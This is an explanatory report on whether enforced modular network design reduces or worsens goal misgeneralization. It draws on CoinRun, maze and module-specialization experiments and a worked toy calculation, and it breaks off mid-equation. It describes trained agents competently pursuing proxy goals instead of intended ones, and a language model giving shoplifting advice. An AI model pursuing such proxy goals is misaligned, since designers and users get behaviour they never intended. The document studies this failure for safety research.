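# Does enforced architectural modularity reduce or worsen goal misgeneralization?

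## What is goal misgeneralization, and what does it mean to enforce modularity?

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. An AI agent can learn to play it well by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a numerical reward. If experimenters then move the coin to a random place in the level, the trained agent still gets past the obstacles but generally ignores the coin and runs to the end. The reward was correctly specified, since the agent had only ever received it for touching the coin.

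Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training reward was correct. The intended goal is what the designers wanted the agent to pursue, in this case the coin. The right-hand end of the level is a proxy, a feature or goal that agreed with the intended one in training but can differ from it later. An agent has a goal in this sense if treating it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it will do, whether or not it has wishes or an inner plan.

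Some researchers hope that networks made of separate, specialized parts will cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Enforced modularity means imposing this separation through the design, a penalty or the training rule, rather than letting it emerge on its own. It might make goal misgeneralization rarer, but it might also produce agents that pursue the wrong goal more skilfully. Few researchers have tested this directly, so most of the evidence comes from related problems, and its relevance depends largely on how closely those problems resemble goal misgeneralization.

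### The first demonstrations

Writers on AI safety had discussed the possibility since at least 2016, but *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental demonstrations. The revised version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), uses a new name for the failure, taken from parallel work in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The game comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced it to test how agents cope with levels they have not seen. A program generates each level from a seed number, so the supply is practically unlimited.

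Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In these levels, the coin was always against the right-hand wall, and the only reward was 10 for touching it. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. These levels are out of distribution, meaning that their conditions differ systematically from those of training. The agents consistently ran for the end of the level across ten training runs with different random starting points.

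It is harder to say how completely the agents ignored the coin, because a randomly placed coin often lies in the path of anything that runs to the right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that blindly cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They attributed the small difference to the agent's skill at staying alive. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, the agent earned almost the same reward as before. In the original experiment, however, Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent blind to it would have, so the coin may have influenced them, but at most weakly.

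In the experiment most relevant to remedies, Koch and colleagues trained separate agents with the coin randomly placed in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. The levels with random coins are disambiguating examples, training cases in which the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour. The researchers counted how often each agent died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end of the level but missed the coin. Agents missed the coin in this way less often as the share of levels with random coins rose, and 2% was enough for a large improvement. Shah and colleagues similarly found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

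Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers widened the region where the cheese could appear during training, performance improved, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. These results are not enough to tell how much variation in training is needed in general.

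In CoinRun the proxy matched the reward perfectly throughout training, but the keys-and-chests experiment, also by Langosco and colleagues, shows that goal misgeneralization can occur without a perfect match. An agent moves through a maze, collects keys and spends one key on each chest it opens. It is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent that rushed for every key did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless and the detour delayed the reward. Agents occasionally got stuck trying to reach the keys in their own inventory, which is displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes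 visiting chests, so the agents had come to treat keys somewhat as an end rather than only as a means to the reward.

Shah and colleagues built an example in which the training data did contain the information needed to tell the goals apart. The agent earned reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Some agents were trained on short episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, these agents kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, even though they had eaten some apples in training and had never been rewarded for a shield. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, removed the problem.

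### How it differs from other failures

An agent can also become incompetent in a new situation, which is called capability misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues illustrate it in their conference slides with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. Shah and colleagues produced both capability and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated well but followed the partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe its own losses. It ended up far worse off than an agent acting at random. Goal misgeneralization is the more worrying failure because the agent remains competent.

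Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two formally by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. A(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over a range of possible goals. D(τ) is its probability if the agent is merely following a rule that maps what it perceives to an action, averaged over a range of such rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the test reward is low and A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average. In a check on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading straight to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.067 for a path that wandered at random. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so researchers mostly judge by watching the agent's behaviour.

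Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, in the sense that a little further training would bring out that capability. In CoinRun, for example, if an agent could not recognize a coin in the middle of a level at all, running past it would count as a failure of capability under their definition.

Reward misspecification differs from goal misgeneralization in that the training reward itself favours unintended behaviour. Koch and colleagues suggest checking for it by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. Misspecification yields a high score, whereas the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores poorly. A system can have both faults at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, and outside toy games it can be hard to tell which is at work. Shah and colleagues discuss the language model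 InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. It may have learned to be informative even when the information is harmful, because the questions it was trained on were innocent. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured the harmful answer.

Goal misgeneralization most closely resembles shortcut learning in classifiers, the networks that sort images or other inputs into categories. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data by relying on a proxy. In one well-known case, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, and it learned to detect snow. Shah and colleagues are willing to call this goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" as the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax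 Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shortcut learning, in which the proxy replaces the correct rule for acting, from goal misgeneralization, in which it replaces the correct goal.

The narrower usage is more helpful here because an agent's skill is easier to tell from its aim than a classifier's. An agent that gets past a level's obstacles but goes to the wrong place shows that it can navigate and that it is pursuing the wrong goal, while a classifier gives only a single answer. Results on shortcuts are still relevant, because the same kind of misleading correlation in the training data causes both failures, but they provide little evidence about sustained pursuit of a wrong goal.

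### Why the network's design could matter

The obvious remedy is to include training examples that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. When these are plentiful, the training reward penalizes the proxy. When they are scarce, training can still produce an agent that pursues the proxy, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove. Suppose a share α of training levels distinguishes the two goals, and scale the rewards so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. Real training never reaches the exact optimum but stops within some margin ε of it. If α ≤ ε, the agent that follows the proxy lies inside that margin, and training may well stop there. If distinguishing levels then make up a share β of the levels the agent meets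 in use, and it loses more than C on each, its average loss exceeds βC.

The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but this does not mean that training will produce one. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. When several goals fit the training data about equally well, which one an agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or gives more frequent reward. In one maze, their agents preferred an object of the familiar colour to one of the familiar shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that the order of training also matters. Across more than 100 training sequences,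 goals learned early could persist through later training.

Modularity is of interest because a network's architecture contributes to its inductive bias, and designers choose the architecture, unlike most other sources of that bias.

### Structure and function

Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) define modularity in *Modular Deep Learning* as a correspondence between the strongly interconnected parts of a system and the functions they perform. Structurally, a module is a part of a network with its own parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and limited communication with the rest. Specialization is the degree to which a module performs one identifiable function that other modules do not. A network with no imposed division into modules is monolithic. The CoinRun agents had a more or less monolithic network, in which a shared image-processing trunk fed two outputs, one choosing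 actions and the other estimating future reward.

Designers can impose the structure directly. The function is another matter, because ordinary training judges only the output of the whole network. Take two modules g and h whose outputs the network adds together. If g gains some extra function k and h loses the same k, the sum stays as it was:

(g + k) + (h − k) = g + h

A clean split in which g handles obstacles and h handles coins earns no higher a training score than a mixed one, provided both modules are flexible enough to represent the mixed split. Two modules may also duplicate each other's work, or one may do nearly everything while the others contribute little.

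Clusters of neurons can form on their own in monolithic networks, but Pfeiffer and colleagues cite evidence that these networks tend not to reuse a given cluster for similar subtasks. There is also more than one way to identify the clusters. A common method treats the network as a graph and looks for groups with more internal connections than chance would produce. But two strong connections can cancel each other out, so a count of connections is an imperfect measure of what one part communicates to another.

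### Four ways to enforce modularity

The most direct way to enforce modularity is for designers to fix in advance what each part of the system does and what information it may pass on. In a CoinRun agent, for example, one part could turn the image into a list of object positions, and a second could choose moves from that list alone. Such a narrow interface, often made up of named concepts, is called a bottleneck.

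With learned routing, training determines which modules handle which inputs. In a mixture of experts, a learned router chooses or weights a few of many parallel modules, called experts, for each input. For example, a language model might send each word fragment to two experts out of dozens. Developers use this design largely because the model can grow without a matching increase in computation. Pfeiffer and colleagues list its known problems, including unstable training and module collapse, in which the router keeps choosing the same few modules.

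A connection penalty lowers a network's score for each link between its neurons, so that only the useful links remain. In a 2013 experiment, researchers evolved small networks to recognize patterns on the left and right sides of a tiny image, and the penalty produced networks with a separate module for each side.

The last method acts on training. A mask determines which data may update which parameters, but all parts of the network can still work together when it runs. For instance, a developer could let texts about computer viruses change only one reserved block of a language model. Developers often do this so that they can later remove the block's influence by ablation, which means switching off or deleting part of a network.

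These methods differ greatly in how much they determine what each part does. A bottleneck of named concepts largely specifies what information crosses the interface. A connection penalty doesn't assign a function to any part, and a mask ties a block to a subject without determining what the block computes. Evidence about one method therefore transfers poorly to another.

### Three questions in one

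Whether enforced modularity reduces or worsens goal misgeneralization depends partly on what counts as an improvement. The title question combines three questions, and a design could do well on one and badly on another.

Dividing a network into modules does not add training examples that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Suppose the intended goal is to reach a coin, but the coin sits by the wall in every training level. Even if one module outputs the positions of both, the module that chooses moves can learn to head for either. Modularity can help here only by making the intended goal easier to learn than the proxy, and a poorly chosen division could instead favour the proxy.

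Enforced modularity may also change how competently an agent pursues a wrong goal. Much of the case for modular networks rests on compositional generalization, which is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of combining a module for the Guaraní language with a module for parsing sentences, which lets a network parse Guaraní without annotated data for that task in that language. This makes the network more capable, and goal misgeneralization requires capability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates the danger with an agent that has one learned model to predict the effects of its actions and another to judge how good those effects are. Better predictions would usually reduce capability misgeneralization, but if the judging model is systematically biased, they also let the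 agent plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

Modularity might make a wrong goal easier to find and correct, which could make it worth having even if it did nothing to prevent goal misgeneralization. If a learned goal sat mainly in one known module, developers could inspect, retrain or remove that module without affecting the agent's other skills. If the goal were spread over several modules, or if another module held a copy, removing one module would leave some of the goal in place, and developers relying on the network diagram would be wrong about where the goal was.

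## Can a network's structure decide which goal it learns?

In the CoinRun training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall always earned the same reward, so more training on those levels could not have taught an agent which of the two its designers wanted. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well. Which goal the agent learns then depends on inductive bias. The network's design contributes to that bias, as do its random starting weights, the training algorithm and the order of the training tasks.

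### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the situation formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is mainly about whether training can make an AI system report what it believes, but the definition is general. Training has goal-environment ambiguity between two goals if, under every set of conditions that occurs in training, exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both. The second goal diverges substantially from the first if, under some other conditions, every policy that is optimal for the second is very bad for the first. The paper sets no numerical threshold for "very bad".

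Their lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent whose behaviour is optimal in training. If the training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, such a method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly under all conditions. In training, this agent's behaviour is also optimal for the intended goal, because the two goals have the same optimal policies there, so the method may produce it. Under conditions where the goals diverge, the agent competently does something very bad by the designers' standards.

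Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Improving the accuracy of the training labels can't prevent this, because they are already correct.

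The lemma assumes that the training method is indifferent between the two agents. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly as the developers not knowing which agent training will produce, and they count the network's architecture among the developers' choices. So the lemma rules out relying on reward alone, but it allows a design with a known bias towards the intended goal. It is hard, however, to know the bias before the agent meets new conditions.

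### What tips the choice in practice

One guess is that a network learns the simplest goal. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, supports this with a geometrical argument. A simple goal constrains fewer of a network's parameters and leaves the rest free to vary. In a space with three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of possible networks, while fixing two leaves only a line. A search that starts at a random point should be more likely to hit the surface than the line. The network would then be more likely to learn "go to the end of the level" than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level".

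The post proposes experiments to test this idea but reports none. Simplicity also depends on the network, because a goal that takes few parameters in one architecture may take many in another. A reader of the post suggested looking instead at the order in which a network learns things. In a tree-chopping game by Shah and colleagues, which the post also discusses, trees grew back faster when more were standing. The agent first chopped trees indiscriminately and only later learned to stop when about six remained. The reward favoured this more complex behaviour, so training eventually replaced the simple one. Under goal-environment ambiguity, nothing pushes the agent beyond whatever it learns first.

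The most detailed evidence on how agents choose in ambiguous cases comes from a maze in which Langosco and colleagues found that agents preferred colour to shape. The agents learned to reach a yellow line and then, given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, generally went to the gem. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) built a simpler version of the maze, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents.

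The researchers began with 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the sequence of training mazes. Each agent faced the same 1,000 test mazes. Most remained competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem.

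The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the red channel can hardly detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that preferred the green line relied on the green channel. When they trained 100 new agents against a plain black background and offered them a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour was therefore an arbitrary choice of channel.

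The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Some preferences appeared in only about 1 agent in 500. For example, only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

The behavior of these agents is close to goal misgeneralization, since they all navigated well but differed in what they navigated to. They had the same architecture, so architecture alone did not determine which goal each agent learned, though it may have affected how likely each goal was. Comparing a modular network with a monolithic one therefore requires many training runs of each, because a difference between two single agents could easily be due to the random seed.

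### Earlier goals and later ones

Brown and Young studied a choice that the order of training can influence. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Twelve agents each trained on one object, and 96 copies of them then trained on a second object, making 108 agents in all. Brown and Young tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, some in colours or shapes that were new to the agent.

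The agents behaved largely consistently in these tests, although nothing in training required them to, so an agent can have fairly orderly preferences that its designers never chose. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicts which object the agent will choose. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure covers almost 300 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze.

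Shape generally outweighed colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The two sets of experiments differ in their objects, image sizes and networks, so the reversal can't be attributed to architecture. The reversal does show that agents don't consistently prefer either colour or shape.

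Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning of the new feature. For example, an agent that had learned to pursue a red object of another shape came to value the cross much less than an agent that trained on a red cross from the start did, because pursuing red objects already earned it most of the reward.

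Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A version that ignored the order of the stages fitted almost as well as the full model, with a prediction error of 0.1534 against 0.1513. A version that used only the last stage did much worse, at 0.2041. Whether an agent ever trained on a goal therefore matters more than whether that goal came first or second. The study used one architecture and one seed for each agent, which is a real limitation because the seed mattered so much in the colour-and-shape mazes, although averaging over many training histories partly compensates for it.

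### How one feature can suppress another

Brown and Young compare the weak learning of new features with gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which considers a class whose examples all contain one feature, while only some also contain a second. Either feature alone identifies the class perfectly. A network trained on these examples learns the more frequent feature and does not classify examples containing only the rarer one with high confidence.

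The cause is that examples contribute less to training once the network gets them right. With the usual loss function for classifiers, called cross-entropy, an example's influence on the next update is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^z)

where z measures how strongly the network favours the correct answer. For an undecided network z is 0 and the influence is 0.5. When z reaches 5, the influence has fallen to about 0.007. If a fast-learned feature has already raised z to 5 on nearly every example, there is little pressure left to learn anything else from them.

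*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, meaning that progress on one changes the training signal for the other. The proof assumes two classes of examples and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly during training.

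They also demonstrate the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units, the units between its input and its output, to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, several standard training adjustments and a change of architecture all failed to bring back the curved boundary.

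A penalty on large outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling, did help. It keeps the network from becoming very confident based on one feature, so the examples continue to provide a signal for learning the others. But balanced learning only partly addresses goal misgeneralization. An agent that has learned to value both the coin and the wall must still choose between them when they are in different places, and the penalty provides no information about which one the designers intended.

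Separating modules may not prevent starvation, even though coupling is part of the cause, because modules with separate parameters can still share an error. If two modules add their outputs and the first already gives the right answer, no error remains for the second to correct.

### The same cues in a shared and a divided network

A small example, calculated for this report and not an experiment, shows what separation can do in these circumstances. A network must output +1 or −1. In training, an intended cue g and a proxy p both always equal the correct answer. The network receives g and k·p, where k = 2 makes the proxy the stronger signal, as a large bright object might be in an image. Training reduces the squared error in very small steps, and each weight (a number that multiplies a signal) changes in proportion to its effect on the error.

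In the first network, both cues pass through one shared hidden unit:

f = v(a·g + k·b·p)

Here a and b are the weights on the two cues, and v is the weight on the unit's output. Because both cues equal the correct answer, the remaining error is r = 1 − v(a + k·b), measured in the direction of that answer. The weights on the cues grow at the rates

da/dt = r·v

db/dt = k·r·v

so b always grows k times as fast as a. If both start near zero, b is soon about k·a. The intended cue then contributes v·a to the output, and the proxy contributes k·v·b, or about k²·v·a. The proxy's share of the output is therefore

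k² / (1 + k²) = 4/5

or 80%. The weight v multiplies both contributions and cancels out.

In the second network, each cue has its own path with two layers:

f = m·g + k·n·p

The number m is the product of the two weights along the intended cue's path, m₁ and m₂, and n is the corresponding product for the proxy. Suppose the weights within each path start out equal, which is what "balanced" means here, and that m and n both start at 0.01. The effect of changing m₁ depends on m₂, and vice versa, so

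dm₁/dt = r·m₂ and dm₂/dt = r·m₁

By the product rule, m grows at the rate r(m₁² + m₂²). The two weights stay equal, so each square is just m, and

dm/dt = 2·r·m

The same steps for the proxy, with its extra factor k, give

dn/dt = 2·k·r·n

Both paths grow like money at compound interest, and the proxy's rate of interest is k times as high. The logarithm of n therefore rises k times as fast as the logarithm of m, which means that

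n/0.01 = (m/0.01)^k

For k = 2, this is n = 100m². Learning stops when the error reaches zero, which happens when m + 2n = 1. Substituting for n gives 200m² + m = 1, so m is about 0.068. The intended cue supplies 7% of the output and the proxy 93%.

If the proxy is half as strong as the intended cue (k = 1/2), its share in the shared network is (1/4)/(5/4), or 20%, which leaves 80% for the intended cue. In the divided network, n = 0.1√m and learning stops at m + 0.05√m = 1. This gives m ≈ 0.95, so the intended cue supplies about 95%.

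| Strength of the proxy | One shared unit | Two separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the intended cue | 80% proxy, 20% intended | 93% proxy, 7% intended |
| Half the intended cue | 20% proxy, 80% intended | 5% proxy, 95% intended |

Separation amplifies whichever cue the network learns faster, but it does not change which cue determines the sign of the output. It therefore worsens misgeneralization when the network learns the proxy faster and reduces it when the network learns the intended cue faster. For example, when the strong proxy indicates −1 and the intended cue indicates +1, the shared network outputs −0.6 and the divided one −0.86, so both are wrong. A designer who wants separation to help must first make the intended cue easier to learn than the proxy.

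The size of the effect depends on the starting weights. If m and n start at 0.001 instead of 0.01, the strong proxy's share in the divided network rises to 98%, and it approaches 100% as the starting values approach zero. In the shared network, the strong proxy's share stays at about 80% however small the starting weights are.

This fits a more general result in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020), which compares networks that can represent exactly the same functions but have different connections. When many solutions fit the data perfectly, the architecture affects which one training finds. As the starting weights shrink, fully connected linear networks approach the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, the numbers by which the whole network multiplies its inputs. In the example with k = 2, these are 0.2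 for the intended cue and 0.4 for the proxy, which again makes the proxy's share 80%. Networks with a separate path for each input instead tend towards the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours using few inputs. The coefficients are then 0 and 0.5, so the network ignores the intended cue.

### What changes when the cues disagree

All this assumes that the two cues agree in every training case. Even a tiny share of disambiguating examples, in which the proxy points the wrong way, makes complete reliance on the intended cue the single best solution in both the shared and the divided network. Let A be the intended cue's contribution to the output and B the proxy's. Where the cues agree, the output is correct if A + B = 1, which allows any split between them. Where the proxy points the wrong way, the output is correct only if A − B = 1. Both conditions hold only when A = 1 and B = 0.

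A small share of cases in which the proxy points the wrong way may still have little effect on what the network learns first. If that share is α, the proxy's growth rate early in training falls from k times that of the intended cue to k(1 − 2α) times. With k = 2 and α at 1%, the proxy still grows 1.96 times as fast, and the two cues would grow equally fast only if α were 25%. So at realistic shares the network first learns the proxy and then has to unlearn it.

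Whether the divided network recovers depends on how long training continues. At 93% reliance on the proxy, its output is off by about 1.86 when the cues disagree, for a squared error of about 3.5. If such cases make up 1% of the data, the average squared error is only 0.035. Training may stop there if an error of that size is acceptable, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem allows. The network may also recover slowly at first, because a path's growth rate is proportional to its size and the intended cue's path is still small.

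### What the example leaves out

The toy network outputs a single number and doesn't pursue a goal, so it can illustrate why a network might come to rely on a proxy, but not what an agent relying on that proxy would do over a long sequence of actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent's behaviour also affects which situations it encounters, so an agent that runs for the wall from early on will collect different experience from one that wanders.

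The example also has only one task, which probably makes separation look worse than it often is. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) analyse networks in which fixed switches open different paths for different tasks, and they describe learning as a race between those paths. A path learns faster if its input is strongly correlated with the correct output, as the proxy is in the toy model, but weights also learn faster if many paths share them. One of their networks could route each of seven kinds of input to any of seven kinds of output, but it was trained on only four outputs for each input. The middle layer's weights were used in all 28 trained routes, and they learned faster than the input weights, each set of which was used in only four. The trained network also handled the 21 routes it had never trained on.

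Sharing could help an intended cue in the same way. Extend the divided toy network to T tasks that all use the same intended cue, while each has its own proxy. Let the tasks share the first weight u on the intended cue's path, and let each have its own second weight w. The shared weight receives updates from every task, so

du/dt = T·r·w and dw/dt = r·u

So u² grows T times as fast as w², and from small starting values u is soon about √T·w. The intended cue's contribution u·w then grows at the rate 2·√T·r·(u·w), compared with 2·k·r·n for each proxy. If the proxies are twice as strong as the intended cue, the intended cue grows faster once more than four tasks share it. Modules that many tasks reuse could therefore favour a goal shared by those tasks over proxies specific to each one. A design that gave every task its own modules would lose this advantage.

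Finally, the divided toy network gives each path exactly one cue, whereas an actual module usually receives a whole image or text containing both the intended cue and the proxy. Two modules could therefore both learn the proxy. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) also stresses that a modular design does not guarantee specialization.

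## Do modules that are imposed on a network actually specialize?

If training spreads each of an agent's functions across all its modules, the agent is effectively monolithic, and its behaviour is not evidence about whether specialized parts help. Researchers therefore have to check that a network's modules have specialized before drawing conclusions about specialization from its results.

Researchers can test whether modules specialize by recording which inputs activate each module, or by ablating a module and seeing which abilities suffer. Ablation gives stronger evidence, because a module can be active without affecting the result much.

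### Two modules with one bit to share

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a small network that seems ideal for specialization. It has two modules of 25 neurons, and each module sees an image of one handwritten digit. The network must name the first or second digit, depending on whether the two match in being odd or even. Each module can therefore do its share by recognizing its own digit and passing on one bit for whether that digit is odd or even.

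The researchers varied p, the fraction of the possible connections between the modules that actually exist. For this network, the standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when none does. They measured specialization in three ways. They trained a separate network to read the digits from each module's activity, they ablated modules, and they checked how closely a module's activity followed one digit while the other varied.

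All three measures rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. Specialization was still weak above 0.4, a level that usually counts as very modular. By the formula, Q is 0.4 when p is 1/9, which leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, far more than a one-bit message needs.

The modules specialized more under tighter limits, with fewer neurons per module, fewer connections between modules, or a narrow bottleneck before the output. When both modules saw both digits, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize both, since nothing discourages a module with spare capacity from processing the other digit too. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes a similar result for two preset groups of neurons. The task had two independent memory channels, but the groups did not specialize by channel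 unless training penalized the information they shared.

### A benchmark with known rules

With ordinary data, nobody knows what the right division of labour would be. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, got round this by generating data from rules of their own. In the simplest version, a network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that identifies the rule. The correct answer is

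y = α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂

where each rule has its own coefficients α and β. The modular networks have as many modules as there are rules, so perfect specialization means that each module handles exactly one rule. Other versions have rules suited to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and to attention, the mechanism with which language models relate the words of a text to one another.

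The researchers compared four kinds of model, which differ in how much of the division training has to discover.

| Model | What sets each module's contribution |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is only one network |
| Modular | Learned from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | Learned from the rule label alone |
| Ground-truth routing | Fixed in advance, with one module for each rule |

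They measured collapse, meaning that some modules go largely unused, separately from specialization. If there are R equally common rules and R modules, and p(m) is the share of the work that goes to module m, the collapse of the least-used module is

1 − R·min p(m)

With four modules, this measure is 0 if each does a quarter of the work, 0.6 if the least-used module does a tenth, and 1 if one module does nothing.

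One of the measures of specialization is

1 − I(m; r) / log R

where I(m; r) is the mutual information between module and rule, or how much knowing the rule reveals about which module is active. It is 0 for perfect specialization and 1 if the choice of module has nothing to do with the rule. A second measure compares the actual routing with the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. A third tests whether the use of the modules changes in step with the frequency of the rules. A router that picks modules at random has no collapse and no specialization at all, so evenly used modules are not evidence of specialized ones.

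Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. Networks with ground-truth routing performed best in most comparisons, especially when there were many rules. With few rules, monolithic networks often did about as well or better. Networks that had to learn their routing generally beat monolithic ones, but often by a small margin, and both collapse and poor specialization got worse as the number of rules grew. Giving the router only the rule label as input helped only slightly. Training did not find the perfect division, even though the modular networks could represent it.

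Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, explain how collapse happens. At the start, the modules are random and the router has no good basis for choosing between them. One module happens to do slightly better, so the router picks it more often. That module then gets more training and improves further, until the router stops trying the others. In one illustration, the data points lie along two different lines and the router can choose from three modules. The module that starts closest to the data ends up fitting a single compromise line through both groups, while the other two go unused. Slowing the router's learning or rewarding it for using varied modules can help, but neither works everywhere.

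These experiments don't directly test goal misgeneralization, because the data contained no proxy that a network could have followed instead of the correct rule. Mittal and colleagues tested their networks out of distribution by giving them more widely spread inputs or sequences of a different length, which measures how competent a network is.

### What a module must not see

Jarvis and colleagues worked out mathematically when the modules of a linear network specialize, and their theory includes a proxy of sorts. In their main example, an agent is told to find one of eight objects, each of which is large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The command contains these features and a label unique to the object. The agent must output some turns, which depend only on the features, and a memorized routine, which is different for every object.

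The agent can work out the turns from the features or look them up from the label. Both methods are perfect on the training data, just as the coin and the wall are equally good guides in CoinRun. But they generalize differently, because looking up the turns fails for a label that never occurred in training. Jarvis and colleagues call a network systematic if it learns the simpler structure separately from the rest. They define "simpler" by rank, which here is the number of independent examples needed to determine the rule. The full task has rank 8, so the network must see every object. The part that links features to turns has rank 3. Three different objects picked at random determine it 57% of the time, and four determine it 91% of the time.

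To find out what a network learns, they split its overall mapping into modes, each of which ties one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. From small starting weights, the strength π of a mode follows an S-shaped curve:

π(t) = (λ/δ) / (1 − (1 − λ/(δ·π₀))·e^(−2λt/τ))

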